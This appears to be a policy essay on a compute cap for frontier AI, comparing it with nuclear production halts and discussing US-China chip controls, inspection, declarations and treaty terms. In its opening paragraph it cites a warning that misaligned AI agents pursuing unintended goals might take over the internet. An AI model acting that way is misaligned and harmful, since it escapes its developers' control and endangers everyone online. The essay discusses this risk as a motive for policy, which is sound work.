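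One reason for more hope about a compute cap is that some AI developers fear their own products as well as their rivals'. The nuclear states feared each other's weapons, so none had quite the same reason to want a limit on itself. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents, meaning agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, might be able to take over the internet. A developer who believes that could want more compute and still prefer a world in which everyone has less.

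Verification is more valuable for a compute cap than it would have been for the nuclear halts. The United States could stop making plutonium without knowing what Russia was doing, because it didn't want any more. OpenAI and Anthropic would be giving up compute they want, so they need to know that others are giving it up too.

### Who would stand where Pakistan stands

China can most plausibly claim to be in Pakistan's position. A cap on new chips would preserve the American lead, and a cap on the size of training runs would let the country with more chips do more of them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

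The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. China would then have to accept both a slower pace and restricted chip supplies. On 16 November the US government went further, announcing restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

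Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. If China is six to 12 months behind and does not slow down, a six-week American delay would use up 12% to 23% of the lead. That assumes American progress stops during the delay, so the true loss would be smaller. But repeated delays would add up, which explains why American companies want China included.

China could defeat a cap by continuing to add compute, whereas Pakistan needed a veto over negotiations to block the cutoff treaty. China therefore has to gain something from joining. The table shows three ways to set a cap for one country with 10 million chips and another with 2 million. The figures are invented to show how the rules differ.

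| Rule | Leading country | Country behind | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze what each country has | 10 million | 2 million | 12 million |
| Let both have as many as the leader | 10 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| Let both have an equal share of today's total | 6 million | 6 million | 12 million |

A freeze gives nothing to the country that is behind. Letting that country catch up would remove its complaint but increase the world's compute by two-thirds. Splitting the current total equally would avoid the increase, but the leader would have to give up 4 million chips, which is hard to imagine at present.

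A more practical offer would be for the United States to relax its chip export controls for Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors, just as nuclear suppliers normally require inspection before they sell. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. By then China might not value them enough to accept inspectors, and selling better chips would narrow the United States' lead.

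Other countries could also be held behind. The November rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Xi has warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), and has offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. A cap would have to compete with that offer, perhaps by guaranteeing these countries access to compute for uses such as medicine and science. Someone would have to pay for that compute, and inspectors would have to check how the countries used it.

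Smaller companies have a related objection. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, as arguing that requirements only the leading companies can afford would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, so most smaller companies could ignore them. But a company would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious rival. Public funding for its inspections would reduce that burden without loosening the cap.

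### Designing a cap that could last

The following choices are inferences from the nuclear record and from what companies did in 2026.

A cap would be easier to agree on before anyone reached it. Governments could set the cap above current use and choose a later date for it to take effect, so that nobody had to switch off chips on the day of signing. But companies might rush to buy chips before that date. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap in the meantime, so the agreement would need a schedule for lowering it.

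Owners should declare their chips when a cap begins, because reconstructing past holdings is difficult. The first American figure for highly enriched uranium production was about 5% too low, even though the government had its own records. The same percentage error in a count of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would be about a million chips. Early declarations would let inspectors find such gaps while sales records were still recent.

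Declarations would expose commercial and military secrets. Chinese companies would have a particular reason to refuse, because listing chips obtained despite American export controls would help the United States enforce those controls. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, but that would reward companies for evading the controls.

Inspectors need a right to stay. METR's researchers are a good start, but a company can withdraw their invitation just when they become inconvenient. A law or treaty could guarantee their access and require the company to explain any refusal. Companies would have to give up some secrecy and staff time. Chinese companies would also be unlikely to admit an American non-profit, so an international system would need inspectors whom both the United States and China trusted.

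An agreement's rules on expiry matter as much as its length. The American draft treaty of 2006 would have lapsed after 15 years unless every party agreed to extend it, and the Conference on Disarmament's 1998 negotiating committee lapsed when members did not renew it. A compute cap could instead continue unless a majority voted to end it, with a review every year or two to adjust the limits. Companies and governments would be slower to join a cap that was hard to leave. A short first term might persuade more of them to join, but it would also let them prepare to expand rapidly when it ended.

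No single member should be able to stop the work. An agreement could take effect once countries with, say, 80% of declared compute had joined. Only a country with more than a fifth of the total could then block it alone. Countries outside the agreement might attract companies that wanted to avoid the cap. If members could tighten the limits by majority vote, those who lost the vote might leave.

Supporters could begin with national laws and connect them later. This would avoid waiting for every country, but early laws would leave foreign rivals free to expand. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, proposes complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. In the United States, Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a law. He told Asia-Pacific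 leaders in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
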